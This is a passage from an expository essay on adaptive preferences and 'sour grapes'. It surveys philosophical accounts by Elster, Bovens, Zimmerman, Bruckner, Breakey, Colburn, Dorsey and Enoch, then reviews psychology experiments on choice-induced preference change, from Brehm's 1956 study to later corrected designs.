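Mongin complained that when Elster went beyond the language of economics, he didn't make clear what he was adding to it. One example is Elster's claim that people who adapt tend to downgrade what they can't have, while planners tend to upgrade what they can. Mongin accepted that this might be accurate, but said it was hard to translate into ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero.

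The journalist's invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that having no job at all is worth 0 to her, and that she raises her satisfaction with the weekly from 6 to 11:

| | National paper | Local weekly | No job |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| After she upgrades the weekly | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The same preferences on another scale | 5.45 | 6 | 0 |

In ordinary utility theory, one can replace any set of cardinal utilities *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number, just as one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is the second row multiplied by 6/11, so both rows represent the same preferences. But someone who compared the last row with the first would say that she had downgraded the national paper and left the weekly alone. The theory provides no way to decide between this description and the one based on the second row.

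Elster could reply that his opponent, the classical utilitarian, has already gone beyond ordinary utility theory. A utilitarian who can compare the journalist's satisfaction with her editor's can presumably also compare it with her own a year earlier, and so can set the scale. This seems fair, but it means Elster's claim that planning leaves people "cardinally better off" is about how satisfied they are, and their preferences alone could never confirm it.

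Mongin was more interested in Elster's claim that adaptation tends to overshoot and planning doesn't, because the two processes would then differ in a way that people might observe. He regretted that nobody had tested it. A test would have to exclude people who had done both. The soldier who asked to go to the front and then became far too indifferent to danger has certainly overshot, but he planned part of the change and adapted for the rest, so his case isn't evidence either way.

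### The fox who still likes fruit

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) proposed looking at the preferences a person ends up with. He argued that these are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes.

Bovens explained the idea again in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), a paper about policies that steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. The fox has lost his appetite for the grapes he can't reach, but he is still the kind of fox who likes juicy summer fruit. His preference about eating this bunch doesn't fit his preferences about acts of that type. Bovens therefore thought there was no plain answer to whether the fox wants the grapes, since in one respect he does and in another he doesn't. Bovens said the same of someone who signs a timeshare lease under the influence of a clever salesperson.

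Suppose the journalist has always wanted a large readership and months to spend on a single investigation. If she has sour grapes, she still wants both but no longer wants the one job that offered them. If she has planned her character, she may have come to think it more important to know the people she writes about. That gives her a reason to prefer local papers in general, and her preference for this weekly follows from it. Colburn reports that Bovens held that in a typical case of character planning "I can adjust my reasons for the ranking at hand", whereas in sour grapes people adjust the ranking without thinking about what makes things of that type desirable.

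This proposal has two advantages over Elster's. It gives Barry an explanation of what is wrong with sour grapes, which is that people who have them are at odds with themselves. We can also look for the conflict by asking the journalist what else she wants, without finding out what went on in her mind last year.

But preferences can also become coherent through more sour grapes. Bovens noticed that the fox might turn against summer fruit altogether after a few more failures. Suppose nine more newspapers reject the journalist, and by the end she no longer cares about readers or investigations. Her preferences now fit together perfectly, though she did nothing to bring this about. If coherence is the test, she had sour grapes after the first rejection but no longer has them after the other nine, whereas Elster would surely have said that she had got worse.

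The test can also count an attitude as sour grapes when it is not. A pupil of Epictetus who has trained himself not to mind losing a jug, but would still be distraught over a broken vase, has incoherent attitudes to the two losses. Yet he has followed his teacher's advice to begin with small things. It would be odd to say that his indifference to losing jugs is sour grapes until he feels the same way about vases.

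In 2008 Bovens added a further test, which is to put the grapes within reach. If even a fox who has turned against all summer fruit would eat grapes again after finding a few low-hanging bunches, Bovens would say that his change of preference was too short-lived to be genuine. The test resembles Elster's test of reversibility and, like it, fails when resignation outlasts its cause. It would also count against a sensible planner such as the journalist, who might deliberately learn to love the weekly while fully intending to leave if the national paper ever offered a job.

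By then Bovens was asking whether a person genuinely has a new preference, not whether the preference is autonomous. A man could genuinely, coherently and permanently dislike grapes only because he once failed to reach some. So Elster could accept Bovens's tests as useful clues to how a preference arose and still insist that its autonomy depends on that origin.

### Rickard and Sandven on rationality and causes

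Some of Elster's readers gave the typical effects of adaptation a larger role than he did. Colburn thinks that Rickard did this in *Sour grapes, rational desires and objective consequentialism* (1995), and that Rickard seems to treat Elster's description of those effects as a definition.

Defining sour grapes as the downgrading of what one can't have would wrongly exclude the parents who grew fond of their second-choice school and include the pupils of Epictetus who practised detachment on their jugs, although it would remove the need to investigate drives. Elster had avoided this problem by writing that adaptive preferences "typically" take the form of downgrading.

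Tore Sandven criticised Elster's account more broadly. In 1995, Sandven published a paper on Elster's distinction between intentional action and "pure causality". In the second of the two parts of *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Sandven argued against the view that autonomy and rationality are fundamentally incompatible with adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve. Sandven attributed this view to Elster and traced it to a defective conception of human experience and rationality, which Sandven considered typical of rational choice theory in general.

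This seems to overstate Elster's view. Character planners adjust their desires to what they can achieve, and Elster thought they could do so without becoming any less autonomous. He objected only to adjustments that people don't direct.

The criterion may still rule out too many desires. A girl who grows up in a fishing village and wants to fish has never planned her character, and her desire has obviously been influenced by what was available. Rational choice theorists usually treat a person's circumstances as limits on which wants she can satisfy, but this girl's circumstances also shaped her wants. It would be strange to deny that her desire is autonomous for that reason. Elster can agree, provided that she wants to fish because of what fishing is like and not because she thinks everything else is closed to her. So Sandven seems right that adaptation in a broad sense is compatible with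 autonomy, but Elster didn't need to deny it.

Elster had meanwhile changed how he described the fault. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he placed the source of the change in desire outside the person, which avoided any suggestion that planned desires have no causes. The new wording also explains why there is nothing wrong with getting hungry, which people rarely plan but which comes from inside them.

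Distinguishing between sources inside and outside the person causes trouble in other cases, however. When the farm labourer discovers the city's theatres, the source of his new preference is outside him too, and Elster thought such learning entirely respectable. The drive that relieves the fox's frustration is inside the fox. Elster would have had to explain which sources matter. The obvious answer is that learning gives people reasons and sour grapes doesn't, but this answer doesn't use the distinction between inside and outside.

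### Killing a desire on purpose

In 2003 the philosopher David Zimmerman asked when people are responsible for their preferences. We usually hold a man responsible for acting on a preference he gave himself by building his own character, but not for acting on one that somebody else gave him without his consent, by hypnosis, conditioning or tampering with his brain. Zimmerman thought that responsibility depends on more than who produced the preference, because people can also make themselves less free.

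Zimmerman didn't think Bovens had explained what was wrong with sour grapes. According to Colburn, Zimmerman complained that Bovens concentrated on the content of people's preferences and so missed some important kinds of adaptation. One of Zimmerman's foxes comes to believe, for the sake of his peace of mind, that *all* vermilion grapes are sour. Since he believes this of the whole type, his view of the bunch on the vine doesn't conflict with his view of other grapes of the same colour.

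A defender of Bovens could say that this fox has only acquired a false belief, but the example also works without the false belief. Suppose the fox knows that vermilion grapes are sweet and, after failing to reach one bunch, stops caring for any of them. His new preference is general and involves no mistake about the fruit, but it still looks like sour grapes.

Zimmerman's other case, which he called self-abnegation, is harder for Elster. People whose options have shrunk drastically set out to get rid of the desires they can no longer satisfy. For example, a medical student might live in a country whose new rulers ban women from the universities. She finds it unbearable to go on wanting to be a surgeon, understands exactly why, and decides to stop wanting it. She gives away her textbooks and avoids her old classmates. Whenever she catches herself picturing an operating theatre, she makes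 herself think about dinner, and after two years the desire is gone.

She saw that she was frustrated, knew why, and acted on a second-order desire, so by Elster's criterion she planned her character. But few people would describe her as having taken charge of her life, and Zimmerman thought that self-abnegation could compromise a person's freedom and autonomy just as sour grapes can. It is hard to say how she differs from someone who builds her character in the ordinary way, guided by her own values.

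Elster could repeat that he claimed only that planning needn't make people less autonomous than they were, not that it makes them autonomous. The rulers took away the student's freedom when they closed the universities, and she lost no more of it by giving away her books. This reply has considerable force. If we condemned every plan that people adopt because someone has oppressed them, we would have to condemn Epictetus, who had been a slave.

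But his reply assumes that only the ban has made her less free, and that may not be true. While she still wanted to be a surgeon, she had a reason to study in secret, try to leave the country or join a protest. If she has rid herself of the desire so thoroughly that she sees no point in any of these, the rulers no longer need to stop her. Elster's no-reversal condition wouldn't detect the change if she is now merely indifferent between surgery and keeping house, and he might even have taken her indifference for a Stoic's self-mastery.

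A better reply is to ask what else she gave up along with the desire. She might have stopped wanting to be a surgeon while still believing surgery is worth doing and the ban is unjust. If the universities reopened when she was fifty, she might not apply, but she would tell her daughter to. Her plan would then have spared her some pain without changing her mind about medicine. If she would instead tell her daughter not to bother, because women are happier at home, it is much harder to believe that her own values guided her, even though she changed her desires deliberately and remembers doing it.

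## Endorsement, covert influence and the sceptics, 2009 to 2018

In 2009 Donald Bruckner, a philosopher at Penn State University, argued that other philosophers had dismissed many adaptive preferences as sour grapes when they were perfectly rational and worth acting on. As Breakey reports, Bruckner counted an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. She needn't have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. On this view, how the medical student lost her wish to be a surgeon may matter less than what she would think of the change if she examined it.

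The parents who grew fond of the school that had a place for their child never set out to like it, and they may never have wondered why they do. But if someone asked, they would probably say that the teachers are good and that they are glad to have stopped regretting the other school, which is enough to pass Bruckner's test. The underpaid man who developed simple tastes might fail it if an hour's thought would leave him annoyed that he never asked for a raise.

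Bruckner admitted that he hadn't worked out what "reflective" should mean. A man might think hard about his preferences for tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, and endorse all three even though they are circular, so reflection alone isn't enough. But requiring full information about every alternative would be far too demanding. The choice of standard matters because a woman who grew up where no woman owned land might endorse her lack of interest in land after five minutes' thought, but not after a year among women who farm their own fields.

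More thinking might not help if her standards for judging her preferences have adapted too. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. The community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer having that preference, then to prefer having this second preference, and so on. He would pass Bruckner's test easily, but only because his community has influenced him so thoroughly.

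### Giving up and running down

Breakey used Bruckner's test in 2010 to defend a narrower class of preferences. He thought that critics had confused several ways in which people respond to wanting what they can't have. Suppose a man's girlfriend has left him and won't come back:

| Response | What he might say |
|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | "I want her back, but it's wrong of me." |
| Resignation | "I want her back, but what I want doesn't matter." |
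| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting her back made me miserable, and I've stopped." |
| Sour grapes | "Nobody in his right mind would want her." |
| Habitual disparagement | "Whenever I think of her, I think of her temper." |

Someone who disapproves of his desire or resigns himself to its frustration still has the desire. Breakey thought this was true of the people in several standard examples of adaptive preferences. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum had written about Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. Vasanti hated the abuse and had not come to prefer it, but she believed that her hating it gave nobody a reason to do anything.

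Breakey named Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans, who noticed that people are happier without desires they can't satisfy. Such desires cause anxiety and then disappointment. Wanting something can also be unpleasant in itself, like an itch, and pursuing a hopeless desire takes time and effort away from desires that might be satisfied. As Epictetus taught, giving up a desire that other people could frustrate also gives you more control over your life.

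Elster could have agreed with all this if the adaptation was deliberate. Breakey went further and counted a change as Hellenistic adaptation even if it was largely unconscious, as long as the person was aware on some level that pursuing the thing wasn't working and was dissatisfied with that. He pointed out that most cases fall between a Stoic's training and a change nobody notices, as when people burn their old photographs or tell themselves to grow up. It seems arbitrary to say that a man who burned his photographs planned his character but one who merely stopped looking at them didn't.

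The journalist who thought about night shifts until she no longer wanted to work for the national paper is closer to a case of habitual disparagement, which Breakey believed was Elster's real target. On his account, such people work up a dislike that hides a desire they still have. That would explain why they overshoot, and why they want the thing again as soon as they can get it. It would also mean that their preferences never changed, so Elster's clearest examples of adaptive preferences would be people who only seem to have them.

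Breakey argued that nearly everyone counts their own happiness among their goals, so nearly everyone would endorse having dropped a desire in order to be happier. He made an exception for people who adapt on bad information. Epictetus had described girls who learn at fourteen that men value them only for pleasure, and who start to adorn themselves and place their hopes in that. They are pursuing happiness, but they don't know what other chances of it they have, or how long this kind lasts.

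The medical student might well pass this test. Breakey held that a woman living under illiberal conditions can rationally, and in some important senses autonomously, decide that she doesn't want a working life. But if she concludes that a working life is wrong for all women, including her daughters, that is sour grapes. She had a reason to change her own desires because they were making her unhappy in her situation, but this reason doesn't apply to a daughter who may have better opportunities. Breakey concluded that others should respect such a preference when she refuses a job, but shouldn't use it to decide which jobs to open to women.

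He also doubted that a preference needs a good origin to deserve respect. In his example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and having to stop would be a real loss to her. The example is convincing, but it shows only that her love of tennis matters. Someone could accept that and still deny that she acquired it autonomously.

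### Colburn's three readings of Elster

Colburn agreed with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but thought Elster hadn't explained why. He found three ways of separating adaptation from character planning in Elster's text, and argued that none of them works.

On one reading, adaptation is causal and planning isn't. Colburn dismissed this because planned preferences have causes too.

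Another way to draw the distinction is that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. This is more plausible, but people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Hardly anyone consciously cultivates hunger before lunch or a desire for sleep at night, and a view of autonomy that faulted these desires would be too strict.

Colburn spent the most time on a third reading, on which drives shape adaptive preferences and second-order desires (meta-preferences) shape planned ones. In an example he took from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife has learned to want to be completely obedient to her husband, but she also strongly wants not to wash the dishes. Because she wants to have only obedient desires, she unconsciously suppresses this one. A second-order desire has changed what she wants, but she has hardly planned the change.

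He also gave an example of conscious planning that doesn't depend on a second-order desire. Someone who is always ravenous deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can afford more of it. This example is less convincing, because a person who tries to acquire a taste presumably wants to have it, which is a second-order desire. She may want the taste only as a means to a full stomach, but the journalist's wish to enjoy her job was also a means to something else, peace of mind.

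Elster could try to rescue the third reading with the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy. Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Adaptive preferences would then be bad when the person would reject them on reflection.

The wife in Friedman's example is also a problem for this theory. She would reject her dislike of washing up, yet she would seem more autonomous if she acted on it and questioned her wish to be obedient. Colburn added that this wish might itself be adaptive, if she acquired it because her society offered so little to independent-minded women. But if planning means only that second-order desires shape first-order ones, she counts as a planner by definition, wherever her second-order desire came from. Colburn also thought that Dworkin's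 theory left open the deeper question of why second-order desires should have any special authority.

### Deciding for oneself

Colburn therefore began with a different account of autonomy, which he based on Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as part author of his life. To be autonomous, in Colburn's view, is to decide for oneself what is valuable and to live accordingly. Someone decides for herself to the extent that she meets two conditions:

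- *Endorsement.* If she reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge some such things to be valuable.
- *Independence.* Her reflection is free, or would be free if she reflected, from anything that limits how far we can say she is deciding for herself.

Endorsement requires only a disposition, as Colburn illustrated with a woman who is a talented geneticist and pianist and goes into cancer research. She may never have weighed curing cancer against making music, but she knew about both possibilities and could have explained her choice if asked.

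The independence condition is vaguer. Dworkin, who proposed a similar condition, wanted a principled way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties, such as hypnosis, from those that improve them, but he had no general account. Colburn's partial answer was that people are not independent with respect to a commitment that results from *covert influence*. An influence is covert if the explanation of the commitment is necessarily hidden from the person, meaning that it would not explain the commitment if it weren't hidden.

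He set this out more exactly in a later paper. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn called a preference authentic if satisfying it helps to make the person's life go well, and inauthentic if its explanation is covert. An explanation is covert under three conditions:

1. Some set of true statements, combined with general laws such as those of psychology, guarantees that the person has the preference.
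2. The person doesn't believe that set of statements.
3. It could not happen that those statements explained the preference and the person believed them.

The last condition distinguishes covert explanations, which have to be hidden, from ones that people merely haven't noticed. Suppose a man sees a photograph of Ben Nevis on Tuesday and later wakes up wanting to climb the mountain, but can't think why. If he comes across the photograph again, he may realise what gave him the idea, and he will probably still want to go.

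Colburn thought that covert influence matters because people normally have some authority when they explain why they want things. If a man says he practises the harp because playing it well is valuable, an observer would normally agree that this belief is why he practises. But if a cult has brainwashed a woman, an observer won't accept her story about seeing the light as the reason she joined.

### The ice-cream advertisement

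Colburn borrowed his main example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too quickly for the audience to notice. A woman who did not want ice cream when she came in buys a cone at the interval. If anyone asked her why, she would say ice cream is delicious.

Suppose a friend tells her about the advertisements while she is queuing. Colburn thought that one of three things must then happen. Her desire may disappear, leaving no preference to explain. It may persist because she can point to something good about ice cream, such as its taste, which then explains her preference instead. Or she may be left with a craving that she now disowns but cannot shake off. The advertisements do not explain a preference that she still sincerely holds in any of these cases, so the explanation was covert.

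(The story is a familiar one, but it isn't true. It goes back to an experiment that a market researcher, James Vicary, claimed to have carried out in New Jersey, and he later admitted that he had faked the evidence.)

Ordinary advertising may work in a similar way. Crisp's example was Pongo Peach, a cosmetic that its advertisers link to people's unconscious desire for adventure. Customers would laugh if the advertisers asked them outright whether they had a sense of adventure and told them to buy the cosmetic if they did.

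In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replied that Colburn hadn't shown that anything was wrong with preferences like the woman's. He suspected Colburn of confusing the causes of a preference with the reasons that would justify it. He also distinguished what causes someone to acquire a preference from what causes her to keep it.

These distinctions do seem to weaken the argument. If the advertisements caused the woman's desire at half past eight, nothing her friend tells her at nine can change that. Colburn wrote that if a preference survives the discovery of its supposed explanation, this may show that the explanation was never right. That is hard to believe here, because the woman didn't want ice cream until the cinema flashed pictures of it at her. More plausibly, the advertisements started her desire and the taste of ice cream now sustains it.

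She might also shrug and say that she knows the advertisements made her want a cone but would like one anyway. Colburn thought this unlikely, but he conceded in a footnote that if it happened, subliminal messages would not make such unusual people's preferences inauthentic.

This concession brings his view much closer to Bruckner's. If two people in the audience unknowingly want ice cream for the same reason, Colburn's verdict on each now depends on how that person would react to learning that reason. Bruckner discussed adding a condition that the person would repudiate the preference, and saw signs that Colburn was sympathetic to this. Bruckner also wrote that if he revised his own 2009 article, he would say more explicitly that people must reflect on how they formed a preference as well as on its content. Both philosophers could then ask the woman in the queue much the same question, whether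 she would still stand by her desire if she knew where it came from.

### What the fox could admit

Colburn considered adaptation a paradigm case of covert influence. The fox says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but we would say he doesn't want them because he can't reach them. He can't accept our explanation and keep his own. Once he sees that he believes the grapes are sour only because they are too high, he has no grounds for believing it.

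This works well for a fox with a false belief. But another fox may know that the grapes are ripe and simply have stopped wanting them. If a crow tells him that he lost interest only because he couldn't jump high enough, he can reply that this is probably true and that he is glad to be rid of the desire. He now believes the explanation, which remains correct, and he still doesn't want the grapes. His preference is adaptive by Elster's definition, but its explanation isn't covert. The same is true of the journalist if she agrees with her friend that she is talking herself out of the national paper and continues to do so.

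So Colburn was wrong to hold that adaptation is always covert. A referee of Bruckner's reply made a similar point about adaptive preferences in the broad sense, meaning preferences that people alter in light of their options. Bruckner suggested reading Colburn charitably, as explaining only what is wrong with defective adaptive preferences. On that reading there may be nothing wrong with the relaxed fox, who looks like Barry's "non-rational but fortunate" case.

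Colburn's account deals better with the journalist who came to despise ambition out of sour grapes and then trained herself not to be ambitious. She was a planner by Elster's criterion, because she acted on a second-order desire. Colburn would test that desire too. If she could not go on despising ambition after realising that she did so only because a newspaper had turned her down, the explanation of the desire is covert, and the preference she built on it counts as adaptive however carefully she planned.

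It is less clear what Colburn would conclude about the medical student. She knows exactly why she stopped wanting to be a surgeon, so the influence on her is not covert. But he held that planning can support autonomy only if the person would, on reflection, think well of the character she is trying to acquire. If the student is merely avoiding pain and sees nothing admirable in a woman who doesn't care about medicine, she fails this condition. That seems right, though the result depends on her lack of endorsement and not on covert influence.

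### Is adaptation a red herring?

Colburn conceded that his account wouldn't persuade anyone who thought autonomy unimportant, but he thought such a person would have to explain why adaptive preferences are troubling at all. The philosopher Dale Dorsey answered that adaptiveness isn't what makes them troubling.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dorsey argued that philosophers were mistaken to use adaptive preferences as a reason to change theories of morality, justice and what is good for a person. Preferences play an important part in these theories, and adaptive preferences seem to be exceptions. As *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* summarises his argument, some other normative consideration always explains what is wrong with the troubling cases.

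On one reconstruction, the argument is that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with troubling preferences. If it did, an otherwise harmless preference should be at least somewhat worse for being adaptive. But most children wish they could fly and lose the wish when they learn that they can't, and Nussbaum herself thought they were better off for losing it.

It should also help to compare a troubling adaptive preference with the same preference formed without adaptation. Pettigrew describes a woman in a very patriarchal society who eats too little so that her husband and children can have more, though they already have more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and defends it because her society has punished women who don't. A woman in a freer country, who could always eat as much as she liked, might read a book about feminine self-sacrifice and come to prefer the same diet.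 Her preference wouldn't be adaptive, but she would be just as malnourished, and a doctor would have the same reason to worry. The remaining difference is that the patriarchal society has wronged the first woman, and one can object to that without a theory of adaptive preferences.

The fox example seems to support Dorsey too. If the fox believes the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, he has no evidence for his belief, and he would be no more rational if he had got it from a horoscope. If he has merely lost his taste for grapes, it is hard to say what is wrong with him. If someone fenced off the vine to keep him out, that was unfair whether or not he still wants the grapes.

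Some standard examples also do not involve adaptive preferences. In *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), David Enoch imagined a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she has no great musical talent and chooses philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law isn't adaptive, because she always had it. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to being a great composer. Similarly, a Mormon woman who becomes a man's third wife may prefer this only to remaining single, not to living in a more equal society. According to research that Enoch cites, people with permanent colostomies are happier than they had expected to be, but would still rather not have one.

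*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues, against Dorsey, that some people who adapt make a distinctive mistake, such as deciding that fuel economy matters less because the economical car is unavailable. Enoch identified a more general fault, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two kinds of reason for a preference. An *object-given* reason is about the thing preferred, as when the teenager learns that philosophers earn more than composers. A *state-given* reason is about the benefits of having the preference, for example that she will be happier if she stops wanting to compose. Enoch thought that people should normally change their preferences for object-given reasons. Adaptive preferences respond to state-given reasons, so he considered them always irrational to some degree, though adapting may still be a very good idea overall.

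Dorsey could answer that this fault isn't unique to adaptation either. If an eccentric millionaire paid the teenager to prefer philosophy to music, she would have a state-given reason for that preference, even if she could have become a great composer. Her change of preference would have the same fault as an adaptive one. So adaptation may always involve something irrational, as Enoch held, without being the deepest explanation of that irrationality.

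A state-given reason may also be good enough. Dorsey discussed changes of preference in a later book, *A Theory of Prudence*, and Heathwood (2024) then asked, in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, whether adjusting one's desires to suit the world is as prudent as changing the world to suit one's desires. If it is, Epictetus was right at least about prudence, and people who adapt aren't failing to look after themselves.

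Enoch proposed that a person's preference lacks autonomy if unjust conditions that violate her rights shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. He didn't think that irrationality made adaptive preferences less autonomous. His proposal would explain why the woman who starves herself for her family seems less autonomous than the teenager who gives up music.

Pettigrew objected with the case of a gay man who prefers to solve his problems by himself. He lives in a violently homophobic society and grudgingly joins a group of activists because he can't change that society alone. In time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed on his own. Oppression caused this preference, but Pettigrew was reluctant to call it non-autonomous, and that reluctance seems right.

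He also suspected Enoch of circularity. A society might train women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately selfish, then give everyone a role that suits them. Whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether people's satisfaction is genuine, which depends on whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But by Enoch's criterion, whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch could avoid the circle by defining injustice in terms of rights, without mentioning satisfaction. This would be natural, since he already writes of rights and entitlements, but he would need to say which rights this society violates.

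### The woman who stopped wanting the top job

Colburn describes a woman who once hoped to run her company, lowered her ambitions in response to its endemic sexism, and now sincerely prefers a less powerful role. Suppose that when people ask her why, she says she likes to have her evenings free. Each philosopher would want to know something different about her:

| View | What to find out |
|---|---|
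| Bruckner | Would she endorse her preference if she reflected on it and on how she formed it? |
| Breakey | Did she stop wanting the top job because wanting it made her unhappy, or does she think it isn't worth having? |
| Colburn | Could she accept that sexism changed her mind and still have the preference for that reason? |
| *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* | Is her present role bad for her, or has the company treated her unjustly? |
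| Enoch | Did an injustice shape her preference? |

Now suppose a colleague shows her thirty years of promotion records, and she realises that no woman ever had a chance. She might be furious and find that she wants the top job after all. In that case she fails Bruckner's test, the explanation of her old preference was covert, and Breakey would suspect that she had only been belittling the job.

But she might say that this is obviously why she gave up, and that she would turn the job down now even if the board offered it to her. Bruckner would call her preference rational, and Colburn would find no covert influence. Enoch's criterion still implies that her preference isn't autonomous, because the company's sexism produced it. That is a strange thing to tell a woman who knows what happened to her and has made up her mind. Pettigrew also takes Enoch to hold that choices based on such preferences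 lack the usual protection against interference, but promoting her against her will would be a poor way to make up for thirty years of sexism.

Her contentment does not excuse the company, and Dorsey could reasonably add that nobody needed to investigate her preferences to know that. The board would also have no excuse for passing over the next woman, who may want the job very much. But the board has to decide whether to take this woman's refusal at face value, and how she would react to the records matters to that decision. Bruckner and Colburn could only guess which reaction is more common.

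## What experiments show about sour grapes, 1956 to 2024

Elster claims that people come to think less of things they can't have, and that this happens without their awareness. Psychologists have tested versions of both claims since the 1950s, but most were studying Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, so some of their experiments resemble the fable of the fox and the grapes much more closely than others.

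### Toasters and desk lamps

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm reported an experiment with 225 women students at the University of Minnesota. Each student rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, Brehm let her choose between two of them. He put her choice in its box and placed it with her belongings. Later she rated all eight products again.

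Brehm expected the choice to cause dissonance, because anything good about the rejected product would count against the student's decision. The student could reduce the dissonance by thinking better of what she had chosen and worse of what she had turned down. In one group, 27 students chose between two products they had rated almost equally. After Brehm corrected for the changes expected when people rate things twice, their ratings of the chosen product rose by an average of 0.26 points and their ratings of the rejected one fell by an average of 0.66. Another 30 students were given a product without choosing it, and their ratings of it didn't change after the same correction.

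Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for half a century, with art prints, holidays and many other things, and kept finding that people rated what they had chosen higher than before and what they had rejected lower. The lower rating of rejected options looks very much like sour grapes. In 2010, however, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment would produce this result even if choosing had no effect on anyone's preferences.

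Suppose a hundred students rate a toaster and a lamp in a hurry, and all of them give both products a 6. In fact half of them like the toaster somewhat better and half like the lamp somewhat better. Each student then chooses the product she really prefers. The second time, she rates both more carefully:

| | Toaster, first rating | Lamp, first rating | Choice | Toaster, second rating | Lamp, second rating |
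|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students who really prefer the toaster | 6 | 6 | Toaster | 7 | 5 |
| 50 students who really prefer the lamp | 6 | 6 | Lamp | 5 | 7 |
| Average of all 100 | 6 | 6 | | 6 | 6 |

The chosen product's rating has risen from 6 to 7 and the rejected one's has fallen from 6 to 5, so the gap between them has grown by 2 points, even though nobody has changed her mind. The choices revealed preferences that the first ratings had missed, and an experimenter who sorts the products into "chosen" and "rejected" will mistake the wider gap for a change in preferences.

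Brehm's precautions didn't deal with this problem. The students who received a gift never revealed which of two products they preferred, so they weren't a fair comparison. He also left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. When he checked their ratings, these had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. But Chen and Risen would expect that too, since a student who rates the lamp above the toaster and then takes the toaster probably liked the toaster more than she had said.

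Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the free-choice experiment on a computer, with participants whose true preferences never changed. When these participants chose between two attractive things, the apparent change in preference consisted mostly of lower ratings for the rejected one. An experimenter who saw the same pattern in real people could easily take it for sour grapes.

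### Choosing before and after

Chen and Risen's remedy was to have some people choose only after they had finished evaluating. They asked 80 University of Chicago students to rank fifteen art prints, and later to rank them again. Before the second ranking, half the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made that choice afterwards. Among those who chose first, the gap between the chosen print and the rejected one grew by 2.20 places. Among the others, the gap between the print they would later choose and the one they would reject grew by 1.75 places, although a choice they hadn't yet made can't have caused the change. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

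In a second study, with 100 students, Chen and Risen made dissonance more likely by guaranteeing that the students would get the print they chose. This time the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. So up to half of the apparent effect might have been real, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen used to support their criticism is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. They also pointed out that researchers had found the effect in "blind" choices, in which people pick an option without knowing what it is and so can't reveal a preference. But the 1.75 places don't depend on any theorem, and anyone using the original design still has to explain how much of the effect was there before the choice.

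Other researchers then adopted corrected designs. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication had produced it. In a comparison of two groups, an effect of that size would typically put about two thirds of one group above the average of the other. This is good evidence that choosing changes preferences somewhat, though perhaps not in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large online experiment on decisions under risk, found no such effect.

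Even if the effect is real, rejecting an option is different from being unable to have it. Brehm's students could have had either product, and the one they rejected went out of reach only because they had turned it down, so they had a decision to justify. The fox never chose something else over the grapes and was only disappointed that he couldn't reach them.

Brehm's figures allow a rough test of the fox's situation. A student who chose between the toaster and the lamp also lost any chance of getting the radio and five other products, and she had no say in that. If people generally turn against what they can't have, her ratings of those products should have fallen too. But on average, ratings of products that Brehm had neither offered nor given hardly changed, rising by 0.05 when students had read nothing new about them and falling by 0.07 when they had. This suggests that the free-choice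 effect depends on choosing. It doesn't refute Elster, because many students presumably hadn't much wanted those products, and they could always buy a radio in a shop.

A well-known experiment with children supports the same conclusion. According to Lumen Learning's online textbook, an experimenter told some children not to play with an attractive toy and threatened them either mildly or harshly. None of them played with it. The mildly threatened children came to like the toy less than before, and still did several weeks later, while the harshly threatened children liked it significantly more than the mildly threatened ones did. Dissonance theorists' explanation is that a child who obeys a mild threat needs another reason to leave the toy alone and finds one by deciding that it isn't much fun, whereas a harsh threat is reason enough. But the harshly threatened child is the one who resembles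 the fox, because the toy really was out of bounds, and that child was less inclined to sour grapes.

### Elections and tuition fees

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, came closer to the fable by studying outcomes that people hadn't chosen. They cited Elster and predicted that people would adjust their preferences to fit the outcome they expected, as long as that outcome mattered to them.

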